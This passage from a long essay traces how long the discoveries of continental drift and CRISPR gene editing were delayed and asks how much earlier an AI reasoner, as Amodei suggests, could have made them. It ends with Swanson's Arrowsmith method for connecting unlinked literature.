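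There are good reasons to doubt that this would have gone smoothly. Henri had the formula, a film camera and a correct understanding of the theory, and he still got displacements four times too large. A similar result in 1875, with nobody like Perrin to redo the work, might have discredited the idea for years, much as early failures discouraged careful people from experimenting on bacterial variation. Physicists also had reasons to distrust the rule of equal energies, because it predicted the wrong heat capacities for many gases. Few of them were interested in Brownian motion. Genthon notes that neither James Clerk Maxwell nor Rudolf Clausius, two founders of the kinetic theory, published anything on it. Ludwig Boltzmann, the third, mentioned it in a letter in 1896 but never worked on it.

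Genthon reports that Maiocchi warns against blaming the delay on missing mathematics alone, because the observations were too muddled for any theory to fit them. That is true of the record as it stood, and it would have severely limited someone who could only read. Such a reader could have derived the formula in the 1870s and predicted a displacement of 6 µm in a minute, but would have found no published distance to compare it with. The formula could first have been tested against Exner's speeds of 1900, but the reader would have had to guess the interval over which he judged the motion. The speeds fit the formula if the interval was a tenth of a second, but they are three times too fast if it was a second and three times too slow if it was a hundredth of a second.

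## Continental fit: a hypothesis without decisive evidence, 1596–1967

Anyone with a decent map can see that the two coasts of the Atlantic match. The Flemish mapmaker Abraham Ortelius recorded the match in 1596 and, according to the American Physical Society, thought that earthquakes and floods had gradually separated America from Europe and Africa. A rough version of the right idea was therefore in print throughout the delay, from 1596 to about 1967, but for nearly all of that time nobody had strong grounds for preferring it to coincidence.

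In 1858 Antonio Snider-Pellegrini, a writer living in Paris, published maps of the continents before and after they separated. He pointed to identical fossil plants in the coal of Europe and North America and attributed the split to the biblical Flood, but hardly anyone took notice.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had the idea of continental drift around Christmas 1910 while looking through a colleague's new atlas. His letter of January 1911 already mentioned that the continents fit together better along the edges of their submerged shelves than along their shores (Demhardt 2006, *Alfred Wegener's Hypothesis on Continental Drift*). He did nothing more until that autumn, when he came across a survey of fossils common to Brazil and West Africa. He presented his theory in Frankfurt on 6 January 1912 and expanded it into a book in 1915.

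### Wegener's four kinds of evidence

Geologists of the time explained shared fossils by land bridges that had supposedly crossed the oceans and then sunk. In the published lecture *Die Entstehung der Kontinente*, Wegener (1912) proposed that wherever geologists had assumed a sunken bridge, the continents had instead split and drifted apart. He had a good physical reason, because gravity surveys supported isostasy, the principle that continents are made of light rock floating on denser rock. A continent-sized bridge would also float, so it could not have sunk to the ocean floor.

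| Evidence | If the continents moved | If they stayed where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Matching coasts | One landmass split | Coincidence |
| The same land fossils on both sides | Plants and animals spread across one landmass | They crossed a bridge that later sank |
| Rock belts that stop at one coast and resume on the other | One belt, cut in two | Two similar belts, or one that continues under the sea |
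| Glacial deposits about 300 million years old in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia | One ice cap near the South Pole | Ice in the tropics, with almost none in the north |

The glacial deposits were the best evidence of the four. If the continents had always been in their present places, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached India, which lies north of the equator. In Wegener's reconstruction, which joined the continents, the deposits fitted into an area no larger than that covered by the ice sheets of the last ice age.

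One deposit near Boston, the Squantum Tillite, did not fit Wegener's map. Geologists thought it was glacial and of about the same age, but the map placed it near the ancient equator. In 1924 Wegener and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, suggested that geologists had misjudged its age or its origin. In the 1980s geologists concluded that it was hundreds of millions of years older than they had thought. This was an impressive success for the theory, but it came too late to persuade anyone in the 1920s.

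Wegener did not think the coastlines proved much. In a 1911 letter to Köppen, quoted in Scientific American, he wrote that they had given him the idea but "the proof must come from the geological observations".

### What the fit alone could show

A shoreline is a poor guide to the shape of a continent, because a small change in sea level can move it a long way. The real edge is the continental slope, where the sea floor drops from about 180 metres to more than 3,600 metres within a few miles. Wegener knew this but did not pursue it in detail. Boris Choubert published an accurate fit of the continental edges in 1935, but almost nobody read it. Warren Carey, a geologist in Tasmania, made another in the 1950s by sliding transparent caps over a globe.

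Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who opposed drift for decades, looked at Carey's fit and wrote in 1964 that he simply denied there was any agreement. Everett and Smith, in *Genesis of a geophysical icon*, recall that his colleague Edward Bullard found the fit impressive and suggested that Jim Everett, then a graduate student, should measure how good it was. Bullard, Everett and Smith (1965), in *The Fit of the Continents around the Atlantic*, describe the method:

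1. Mark points along a depth contour on each side of the ocean.
2. Choose a trial centre of rotation. Any movement of a rigid piece over a sphere is equivalent to a turn about one fixed point, so a single centre and angle describe the whole journey of a continent.
3. For each point on one edge, find the point on the other edge at the same distance from the centre, and measure the angle φ between them.
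4. Turn the continent by φ₀, the average of these angles. The misfit is the root-mean-square of what is left, √(average of (φ − φ₀)²).
5. Shift the centre by 2° at a time until the misfit stops falling, then reverse with steps a quarter as long, and stop when they drop below 0.1°. Start again from nearby centres to make sure no better fit exists.

A perfect match would give the same φ for every pair of points and a misfit of zero. For South America and Africa, the result depended on the depth of the contour:

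| Depth of contour (fathoms) | Average misfit (km) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 140 |
| 500 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 190 |

Bullard and colleagues preferred 500 fathoms, about 900 metres, because that contour usually lies on the steepest part of the slope, where its position is best defined. Their final fit used a longer stretch of coast and turned South America by 57°, with an average misfit of 88 km. The largest discrepancy, up to 270 km, was at the Niger delta, which the river has built out into the sea since the continents separated. They left out the delta and the Walvis Ridge, a submarine ridge that also appeared to be young.

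The North Atlantic fit required more judgement. The Geological Society of London credits Alan Smith with deciding to omit Iceland because it is volcanic. Greenland then fitted Europe to within 43 km, and North America fitted both to within 34 km, after the team left out some poorly fitting stretches, including one southwest of Ireland. A gap of 230 km remained between the shelves off Newfoundland and the English Channel. When the team tried to join the northern and southern blocks, Africa overlapped southern Spain. They had to rotate Spain to close the Bay of Biscay, and even then the misfit was 130 km.

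It is hard to say how often chance would produce an average misfit as small as 88 km. Bullard and colleagues gave two reasons: they had chosen coasts that already looked as if they would fit, and neighbouring points along a coast are not independent. If somebody tries 20 pairs of coasts and reports the best, a match that chance produces once in 20 attempts is unsurprising, and this selection reduces the evidence by about 4.3 bits. A hundred points on a smooth curve may also provide little more information than ten.

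*A harbinger of plate tectonics*, a later commentary, describes the 1965 fit as conclusive proof that the continents were once joined. Bullard and colleagues were more cautious and thought much work remained. They saw the fit mainly as a way to make the other evidence more exact. It placed the continents to within about a degree, so geologists could no longer move them around until the rocks matched. With South America and Africa in their computed positions, a folded mountain belt in South Africa lined up with one south of Buenos Aires.

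None of this required a computer, though using one saved a lot of labour. Choubert had managed without one, and Wegener's atlas already showed sea depths. A careful reasoner could probably have made a respectable fit in 1911, but would have had the same doubt about whether the match was a coincidence.

### Forces, bridges and a false measurement

Jeffreys disliked the fit, but his more serious objection was that Wegener's proposed forces were too weak to move continents. Wegener had suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes continents towards the equator and that the tides drag them west. The push towards the equator is at most two or three millionths of a continent's weight, and the ocean floor is strong enough to hold up undersea mountains. Wegener's early editions had also claimed that continental rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300 °C higher than the rock beneath the oceans, so the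 ocean floor would be soft while the continents stayed solid. By 1929 it was clear that most continental rock melts at a lower temperature than the rock beneath the oceans. Wegener had already dropped the claim from the 1922 edition, but without it he lost his argument for a soft ocean floor.

Between 1927 and 1931, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat could make the solid rock of the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, circulate very slowly. The continents would then ride on the moving rock instead of ploughing through it. This answered Jeffreys's point about strength, but Holmes had no measurement to show that the mantle moved. Geologists later accepted plate tectonics as a description of how the pieces of the Earth's surface move while still disagreeing about the forces, so the lack of an agreed mechanism did not always stop them from accepting a theory.

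In 1932 the American geologists Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert, who opposed drift, also revised the land-bridge hypothesis, replacing the broad sunken continents with narrow isthmuses like Panama. A narrow ridge can rise and sink without much conflict with isostasy, so the revised hypothesis explained the shared fossils fairly well, but it did much less to explain the ancient ice in India.

In 1943 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that the distribution of mammals gave no support to drift. This was a fair test of Wegener's dates, which put South America's separation from Africa less than 66 million years ago. The separation actually began more than 100 million years ago, before most modern groups of mammals had appeared, so the distribution of Simpson's mammals could not show whether drift had happened at the correct date.

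Wegener's wrong dates also led him to expect drift fast enough to measure. He believed that Greenland had left Europe during the ice ages. Longitudes measured on Sabine Island, off Greenland's east coast, in 1823, 1870 and 1906 seemed to confirm this, suggesting that the island was moving west by about 30 metres a year. In 1932 Hans Jelstrup measured the longitude again using radio time signals and found a shift of 615 metres since 1870, or ten metres a year. The Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper report of 1934, gives his cautious estimate, after allowing for errors, as 250 metres, or four metres a year. At that speed, Greenland would have taken about 800,000 years to reach its present distance from Europe, which roughly agreed with Wegener's date. The report treated this as valuable support, but the speed and the date were both far wrong and agreed by chance.

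Greenland's true speed is about 2.5 cm a year, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics*, so it moved about a metre and a half between 1870 and 1932. Longitude measurements depended on clocks, and at that latitude the Earth's surface turns through about 124 metres each second, so the apparent shift of 615 metres amounts to a timing error of five seconds. Detecting the real shift would have required timing to an eightieth of a second, which was impossible with the instruments of 1870 or with Jelstrup's. Neither a positive nor a negative result should therefore have counted for much.

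The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had better evidence. In 1923 he travelled to South America with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington to check Wegener's claims. On both sides of the ocean he found the same sequence of glacial deposits, coal-bearing rocks with the same fossil plants, desert sandstones and thick lava. He also found that some formations near the coast of Africa resembled those on the facing coast of South America more closely than they resembled formations of the same age further inland in Africa. Drift predicts this pattern because the two coasts would once have been neighbours, whereas a land bridge several thousand kilometres long gives no reason to expect it.

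### Magnetic evidence and the sea floor

When lava cools, its iron minerals keep a record of the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field lies flat at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. Averaged over thousands of years, its dip angle I gives the latitude λ at which the rock formed:

tan I = 2 tan λ

A lava with a magnetic dip of 49° formed at a latitude of about 30°, wherever it is now. In the 1950s, physicists in Britain and elsewhere used this relation between dip and latitude to trace where the magnetic pole appeared to lie at different dates. Rocks from Europe and North America gave two tracks for the pole, separated by about 30° of longitude. The Earth's field has had only one north pole at a time, and the two tracks roughly coincide if the Atlantic is closed. Many geologists still hesitated because they doubted that rocks keep their magnetism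 unchanged for hundreds of millions of years.

During the Second World War the American geologist Harry Hess commanded a naval transport ship and, according to the European Geosciences Union, kept its sonar running to chart the sea floor. In 1962 he proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides, carrying the continents with it. He called his paper "an essay in geopoetry". Robert Dietz had published the same idea in 1961 and named it sea-floor spreading.

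Magnetometers towed behind ships had already shown that the magnetic field over the north-east Pacific alternates between slightly stronger and slightly weaker in long parallel stripes, usually about 20 km wide. Ronald Mason published the first of these patterns in 1958, but nobody had a convincing explanation until 1963. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, used a survey HMS *Owen* made over a ridge in the Indian Ocean in November 1962. They entered the shapes of two undersea volcanoes into a computer and calculated the direction in which each was magnetised. One direction seemed to be opposite to that of today's field.

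Their explanation combined spreading with evidence that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Rock at the ridge takes on the field's direction as it cools, then moves away. After a reversal, new rock takes on the opposite direction, so alternating bands form on each side of the ridge. The width of a band is the speed of spreading multiplied by the time between reversals, so a band 20 km wide that formed over half a million years means a speed of 4 cm a year. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently. The Government of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* reports that two journals rejected his paper as too speculative earlier that year.

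In 1963 the hypothesis was still easy to doubt because the reversals were only roughly dated and, as Vine (1966) later explained, nobody seemed to have made a large, detailed survey of a ridge crest. Vine and Matthews had also not tried to match the observed profiles in detail.

A better test came from the South Pacific, where the research ship *Eltanin* towed a magnetometer across the ridge between New Zealand and Chile several times in 1965. In *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, Pitman and Heirtzler (1966) plotted one crossing next to its mirror image, and even small bumps in the field appeared on both sides. Malinverno points out that the symmetry was clear to nearly 500 km from the ridge, compared with about 100 km in earlier work. A single spreading speed of 4.5 cm a year matched the bands nearest the ridge to the reversals that other scientists had dated on land,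 back to 3.4 million years ago. At that speed, the latest reversal, 0.7 million years ago, should lie 31.5 km from the ridge.

Pitman and Heirtzler then assumed a constant speed and used the remaining bands to extend the list of reversals to 10 million years. They applied this list to the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, changing the speed to 1 cm a year. The predicted pattern closely resembled the measured one, especially on the eastern side, although they judged this by eye. This is much stronger evidence than a matching coastline, because the whole Pacific pattern had to shrink by the same factor of 4.5 and they could not adjust each band separately.

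The ridges also provided a test that did not depend on magnetism. In many places a ridge breaks off and continues some distance to one side, with a fault joining the two ends. Suppose the northern section lies to the west. If the fault had pulled a single ridge apart, the rock north of the fault would be moving west. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist John Tuzo Wilson predicted that if the ridges were spreading, rock between the two ends would move the opposite way, east on the north side and west on the south side, as each side moved away from its own ridge. The first waves from an earthquake show which way the ground slipped. Lynn Sykes examined these waves in 1967, and Heirtzler, Dickson and colleagues report that the movements agreed with Wilson's prediction.

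Geoscientist's 2025 obituary of Frederick John Vine credits his idea with leading to general acceptance of seafloor spreading and continental drift. Pitman, who worked at the Lamont Geological Observatory, recalled that the *Eltanin* profile caused a profound reaction there, negative among some of his colleagues but positive among most.

### Which evidence had to wait for instruments

| Evidence | Published | What it required |
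|---|---|---|
| Fit of the continental edges | 1935, 1958, 1965 | Depth soundings, available by about 1910 |
| Matching rocks and glaciers | 1912 to 1937 | Fieldwork on several continents |
| Tracks of the magnetic pole | 1950s | Sensitive magnetometers for weakly magnetic rocks |
| Magnetic stripes | 1958 to 1966 | Magnetometers that ships and aircraft could carry |
| Dates of the reversals | 1963 to 1966 | Radioactive dating of young lava |
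| Direction of slip on the sea floor | 1967 | A worldwide set of comparable seismographs |

The magnetic stripes on the seafloor went unexplained from 1958 to 1963, when two groups reached the same explanation almost simultaneously. That delay looks very much like the result of missing data.

The armed forces paid for these instruments but kept some of the results secret. The airborne and towed magnetometers came out of wartime submarine detection. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the work of Vine and Matthews and of Pitman and Heirtzler, and the *Eltanin* was a converted military freighter. The worldwide seismograph network was funded to detect nuclear tests. The US Navy classified detailed charts of the ocean floor, so Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen at Lamont published their maps of the ridges as drawn landscapes, without depth contours. The secrecy probably delayed other geologists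 by a few years at most, but without the navy's money the surveys might have come much later.

The University of Arizona describes another secret, a network of satellite tracking stations accurate enough to detect drift. The Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory received money to build a similar network so that scientists could publish the result. The secrecy affected the direct measurement of drift but not the evidence from the magnetic stripes.

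### Whether rejecting drift before 1955 was reasonable

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with their standards for doing science, and not, as textbooks usually say, because Wegener had no mechanism. They expected a geologist to collect observations patiently and compare several explanations, whereas Wegener seemed to start from a grand idea and look for support. In 1922 the seismologist Harry Fielding Reid listed earlier failed attempts to deduce the Earth's features from a single hypothesis, and put drift among them.

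In a survey of the explanations, Pellegrini (2019) notes that others have blamed the available techniques or American chauvinism for the delay. The claim that the theory came before its time is hard to reconcile with what geologists were writing. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, points out that the heat supplied by radioactivity undermined the old theory of a cooling, shrinking Earth. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

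Frankel (2012), in *The continental drift controversy*, divides the debate into many smaller disputes over subjects such as fossils, glaciers and mechanisms. He finds geologists' caution more reasonable than Oreskes's account suggests. In each dispute, both sides' solutions had recognised difficulties, and drift had no solution free of them until the magnetic stripes were confirmed. *American Intransigence (2007)* is more critical, at least of the 1926 New York symposium that historians often treat as the turning point, and argues that the papers against Wegener there were too weak to justify rejecting every form of drift. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, goes further and blames textbook writers for suppressing the idea. He also says he went looking for cover-ups and "found what I was looking for", which is a good reason to read him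 carefully.

Geologists' support for drift seems to have depended a lot on where they worked. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists did research in the southern hemisphere, so drift addressed questions they weren't studying. Du Toit in South Africa and Edgeworth David in Australia, who worked near the glacial deposits, were early supporters. Europe was more receptive to drift than America, but article counts can mislead. Demhardt found seven articles for drift and four against in a leading German geographical journal between 1912 and 1942, but most of the seven came from Wegener's father-in-law or his brother.

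A rough calculation shows what an impartial reader might have concluded in the mid-1920s. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the reader began with odds of 1 to 100 for drift, since most grand theories of the Earth had failed, and judged the evidence like this:

| Consideration | How much likelier if drift is true | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Matching coasts | 4 times | 2 |
| Shared fossils, which bridges also explain | 2 times | 1 |
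| Matching rock belts | 4 times | 2 |
| Ancient glaciers | 16 times | 4 |
| No known force strong enough | one eighth as likely | −3 |
| Total | 64 times | 6 |

The odds of drift become 64 to 100, a probability of about 39%. The table omits the Greenland measurements because their errors made them nearly worthless. Halving every factor in the table would lower the probability to 2%, and doubling every factor would raise it to 95%. Sensible people could therefore disagree widely, though hardly anyone should have been certain. The calculation also treats the clues as independent, which slightly overstates the probability of drift, because a geologist who is too quick to match rocks may also be too quick to match fossils.

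If the reader then gave du Toit's comparisons two more bits, and Holmes's mantle currents restored two of the three bits lost for the missing force, the odds would rise to about 10 to 1. On these numbers, a passive reasoner could have thought drift probable by 1937, when du Toit published *Our Wandering Continents*, about thirty years before most geologists did. It was reasonable not to believe in drift in 1925, but much harder to justify calling it unscientific, as some Americans did, or leaving it untested.

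A researcher who went looking for evidence could have tested continental drift earlier than anyone did. In 1926 the Swiss geophysicist Paul-Louis Mercanton suggested that magnetism in old rocks could show whether the continents had moved. Instruments of the 1920s could measure the magnetism of many lavas, so somebody could have begun by collecting lavas of several ages from Europe and North America, recording how each sample lay in the ground and comparing the latitudes implied by their magnetism. The dating would have been crude and the objections about altered rocks would still have applied, but British palaeomagnetists began much the same programme in the 1950s.

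## CRISPR: repeats recorded in 1987, gene editing in 2012

Amodei thinks CRISPR gene editing is one of the discoveries that could have come years earlier. He writes that the bacterial system has "been known since the 1980s" and that it took "another 25 years" for anyone to think of using it for editing. This history is recent enough that the dates are easy to check, though people still argue about the credit.

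Japanese researchers published the first CRISPR sequence in 1987, and two groups made the system cut DNA at places they had chosen in 2012. The 25-year gap can mislead, because in 1987 biologists had only an odd repeated sequence in one bacterium. Nobody published the idea that it belonged to an immune system until 2005, and nobody tested the idea by experiment until 2007, so an accepted explanation came 20 years after the first record. In 2008, two biologists suggested in print that the system might be useful outside bacteria.

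### How Cas9 cuts DNA

Viruses called phages infect bacteria. Some bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from past attackers in their own genome, where a repeated sequence of about 30 letters alternates with unique pieces of similar length. Biologists call the unique pieces spacers and the whole arrangement CRISPR, short for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats". Mojica and Montoliu (2016), in *On the Origin of CRISPR-Cas Technology*, describe how it works in *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the source of the most widely used editing tool:

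1. The cell copies the whole stretch into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and chops the copy into pieces with one spacer each. These pieces are the guides.
2. A second small RNA, called tracrRNA, pairs with the repeat part of each guide and links it to a protein called Cas9.
3. Cas9 binds to DNA wherever it meets a short motif (any letter followed by two Gs). If the letters next to the motif match the guide, the guide pairs with them.
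4. Cas9 then cuts both strands, three letters from the motif, which stops the infection.

A biologist can move the cut to any place that has the motif beside it by supplying a different guide. The cell then repairs the break, often losing or adding a few letters, which usually disables the gene. If the biologist also supplies DNA that matches both sides of the break, the cell may copy it in, which lets the biologist rewrite the gene. Two earlier tools, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, made the same kind of cut but needed a new protein for every target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA.

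A guide with 20 matching letters is enough to single out one position in the human genome. Each letter is one of four, so the guide carries 40 bits, and specifying a position on either strand of the genome (3.2 billion letters) takes about 33. The margin is smaller in practice because Cas9 sometimes cuts at places that match only approximately.

### Repeats without an explanation

Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues found the repeats while sequencing a gene of *E. coli*. The same sequence appeared five times, with 32 letters of other DNA between each copy and the next. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, recall that the team took several months to read the repeats accurately, because they fold back on themselves and interrupted the sequencing reaction. The databases held nothing similar. The team mentioned the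 repeats in the discussion at the end of their paper and went no further. Ishino and his 2018 co-authors think the team could hardly have predicted the repeats' function then, because biologists had sequenced too little DNA, especially from viruses and other mobile elements.

In 1991, other researchers found similar repeats in the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. The spacers differed from strain to strain, so doctors and microbiologists could use them to identify strains. Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, first saw such repeats in 1992 in a salt-loving archaeon, a microbe only very distantly related to bacteria, according to Scientific American's *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins*. He published them in 1993 and soon noticed the resemblance to Ishino's. He reasoned that a structure present in both archaea and bacteria must do something important. By 2000 he had found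 it in 20 species.

His first guesses were wrong. In 1993 his group suggested the repeats helped to regulate genes, and in 1995 that they helped to distribute DNA when a cell divides. Others thought the repeats helped microbes live in hot places, but this was based on a biased sample, since most of the archaea sequenced by then were heat-loving species. In 2002 a Dutch team found four genes that regularly sit next to the repeats and named them *cas* genes, for "CRISPR-associated". Two of them resembled genes for proteins that unwind or trim DNA, which made DNA repair seem a likely function.

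### The match with viruses

In August 2003 Mojica turned from the repeats to the spacers. Lander (2016), in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, reports that Mojica copied about 4,500 spacers, one at a time, from a word processor into a program that searches DNA databases. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had grown since. This time 88 spacers matched known sequences. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* reports that 47 matched phages, 10 matched plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to each other) and 31 matched ordinary chromosomes. One *E. coli* spacer came from a phage called P1, and microbiologists already knew that the strain carrying that spacer resisted P1.

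One good match was strong evidence of where a spacer came from, because a given 32-letter sequence would turn up by chance in a database of 100 billion random DNA letters only about once in 90 million searches. But only 57 of the 4,500 spacers, or 1.3%, matched a phage or plasmid. The five repeats that Ishino read in 1987 had four spacers between them, so even with the databases of 2003 he would have had about a 5% chance of a match. He would have needed about 54 spacers for a 50% chance. These estimates assume that all spacers were equally likely to match, which is surely wrong in detail, but they support his view that the answer was out of reach in 1987.

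Two French groups reached the same conclusion separately. Christine Pourcel and Gilles Vergnaud had access to 61 plague samples that the French defence ministry had kept from an outbreak in Vietnam in the 1960s. The strains were nearly identical except that some had extra spacers, always at the same end of the array, and many of these matched a phage. Alexander Bolotin's group found that bacteria with more phage spacers tended to resist phages better. Philippe Horvath, who worked for a maker of bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese, noticed the same link in late 2004 but did not publish it at the time.

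Mojica's paper took 18 months to appear. *Nature* rejected it in November 2003 without sending it to reviewers, and three more journals turned it down. He said in Technology Networks' *Francis Mojica* that one journal found the work not interesting enough, another wanted more experimental proof, and his group almost gave up on publishing it. The *Journal of Molecular Evolution* published it in February 2005 after a year of review and revision, so the four rejections accounted for roughly six months of the delay. Four journals also rejected the plague paper, which came out in March 2005.

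The request for proof was reasonable by the field's standards, and the proof took another two years. Horvath, Rodolphe Barrangou and their colleagues exposed a strain of *Streptococcus thermophilus* to two phages. The bacteria that survived had gained new spacers matching the phages, and those with more new spacers were more resistant. Phages that could still infect these bacteria had a single changed DNA letter in the matching stretch. When the researchers disabled *cas9*, the immunity disappeared.

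### From immunity to editing

In 2005 Bolotin guessed that the guides blocked the RNA copies of phage genes. This was plausible because plants and animals have a defence that works this way, called RNA interference. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer tested the guess in 2008. Into a plasmid gene that matched a bacterium's spacer, they inserted a sequence that cuts itself out of any RNA copy, so that only the RNA still matched the spacer. The bacterium stopped blocking the plasmid, so the target had to be DNA.

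Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer saw at once that a system that cuts DNA at any chosen sequence could have "considerable functional utility" outside bacteria, and in 2008 they applied for a patent that covered editing genes in plants and animals. They had no experiments to support that part and eventually abandoned the application. Also in 2008, John van der Oost's group designed their own spacers against a phage and made *E. coli* resistant to it.

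Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel found the next missing piece, tracrRNA, without looking for it. They were cataloguing all the small RNAs in *S. pyogenes* with new machines that read millions of sequences at once, and the third most common kind was previously unknown. It came from a stretch of DNA next to the CRISPR repeats, and 25 of its letters paired almost perfectly with the repeat. They published the finding in 2011.

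In 2012 two groups combined the parts in a test tube, which makes this another simultaneous discovery. Virginijus Siksnys's group in Vilnius submitted a paper (Gasiunas and colleagues) to *Cell* on 6 April. The journal rejected it six days later without review, and it appeared elsewhere in September. Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna (Jinek and colleagues) submitted theirs on 8 June, and it appeared online on 28 June. They also joined the two RNAs into one, which made the tool simpler. In January 2013 Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups both reported editing in human cells. The short fused RNA worked poorly in those cells, so both groups had to use a longer one.

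Much of this detail comes from Lander, who headed the Broad Institute, where Zhang worked. MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) warned that readers might find his account partial to one side of a patent dispute, and Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* complains that he repeatedly plays down Doudna and Charpentier. Mètode's *The Nobel Prize that went by* calls their pioneering role in proposing the editing tool indisputable. For the length of the delay, what matters is that Marraffini and Sontheimer's suggestion was in print in 2008 and researchers took until 2012 to make it work.

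### What each wait was for

| Period | Length | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to August 2003 | 16 years | Enough sequenced microbes, phages and plasmids |
| August 2003 to February 2005 | 18 months | A willing journal |
| 2005 to 2007 | 2 years | The immunity experiment |
| 2007 to 2011 | 4 years | Experiments on the target and the parts, including tracrRNA |
| 2011 to June 2012 | About a year | Test-tube experiments |
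| June 2012 to January 2013 | 6 months | A version for human cells |

The long first wait seems to reflect missing data, because the idea of immunity came within a week of the matches, though it was not obvious. Nautilus' *The Unbearable Weirdness of CRISPR* points out that nobody had ever seen, or even looked for, this kind of immunity in a microbe. Yet several groups reached the idea within about a year and a half of each other.

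Gene editing also depended on a discovery outside microbiology. Biologists found only in the mid-1990s that cutting both strands of DNA at a chosen place makes it much easier to change a mammal's genes there, so in 1987 nobody would have known to look for a programmable DNA cutter.

### What a reader could have worked out

In 1995 a passive reasoner would have known of repeats from *E. coli*, the tuberculosis bacteria and two salt-loving microbes. It could have inferred that the repeats mattered, as Mojica did. It could also have noticed that spacers change faster than the DNA around them and asked what differs so much between closely related strains. Viruses would have been a good answer, since biologists already knew that bacteria use cutting enzymes against them. But with few spacers and few phages to compare, immunity would have been one guess among several.

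By August 2003 the same reasoner could certainly have found the match, since Mojica did it with a search program. It might have found it sooner by repeating the search whenever the databases grew. A year or two sooner seems a fair guess, given that Mojica's earlier search failed, but the answer depends on when the first matching sequence was added, which someone could still check in old copies of the databases. The reasoner could not have settled whether the guides attack RNA or DNA. Bolotin's guess of RNA was sensible but wrong, although some CRISPR systems do cut RNA.

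A reader in 2008 had the most to gain from searching the existing data. The idea of using CRISPR for editing and the suggestion that Cas9 does the cutting were both in print, and the available genome sequence of *S. pyogenes* included the DNA that codes for tracrRNA. A search of a few thousand letters on each side of the repeats for a sequence that pairs with them would have found 25 letters that fit almost perfectly. The odds of that happening by chance are less than one in a million, even allowing three mismatches. But there was little reason to search, because the *E. coli* system works without a second RNA. Charpentier's software had already marked the region as a possible RNA gene, but she could not make much progress on it until she had direct measurements of the RNA.

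### How much of the 25 years was avoidable

A passive reasoner could perhaps have shortened the delay by three to six years. About three of those years would come from finding the match a year or two earlier and publishing it without the 18-month wait, and up to three more from spotting tracrRNA in 2008. The six-year figure assumes that others would have done the experiments as soon as the reasoner suggested them.

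The best argument for Amodei is that his AI would reason actively. The immunity experiment needed a bacterium, two phages and a way to read a short stretch of DNA, all of which laboratories had by the early 1990s. Someone who wondered where the spacers came from could have grown bacteria with a phage and read the repeats of the survivors, without waiting for the databases. If this had happened in 1995 and the later steps had taken as long as they did, gene editing in human cells would have arrived around 2001, about 12 years early. That makes "years earlier" a fair description, although most of the gain would come from doing an experiment sooner.

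It also assumes a lucky choice of bacterium. Ishino and colleagues estimate that about 90% of CRISPR systems use a complex of several proteins, as the *E. coli* system of 1987 does. The other 10% are the simpler kind that includes Cas9. A reasoner in 1995 would also have had many other unexplained sequences to choose from. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, notes that *E. coli* still has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, and thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. An AI that could run many projects at once would have less need to choose well, but so would a field with more people in it. Mojica's laboratory went years without funding, so a few more microbiologists might have shortened those 12 years.

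## Findings that were available but unconnected or ignored

Mojica could not match his CRISPR spacers until the sequence databases had grown. In some other cases, every finding was already in print, and somebody only had to connect two of them. These cases are the best evidence for the view that delays reflect missing ideas, because someone could have made the discovery by reading alone.

In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for published findings that no one had connected. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explains why he expected to find some. Scientists cope with the growth of research by specialising, and a specialty that gets too big splits. The number of pairs of specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties, from 4,950 pairs for 100 specialties to 19,900 for 200. For most pairs, hardly anyone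 reads the literature of both specialties.

### From A to B to C

Suppose one group of articles shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Then A may affect C, and if the two groups never cite each other, perhaps nobody has noticed. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, a medical researcher, later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with the search. It works like this:

1. The user picks a problem C, such as a disease, and a possible influence A, such as a food. The program can also suggest candidates for A.
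2. The program collects the titles of articles on each from MEDLINE, a medical database that had 8 million records in 1996.
3. It lists every word that appears in both sets of titles, leaving out about 5,000 words that are too common to help. The remaining words are candidates for B.
4. The user reads the articles to see whether A really affects B and B really affects C.
5. The user checks whether the two groups cite each other, or whether any later article cites both. If not, the connection is probably new.

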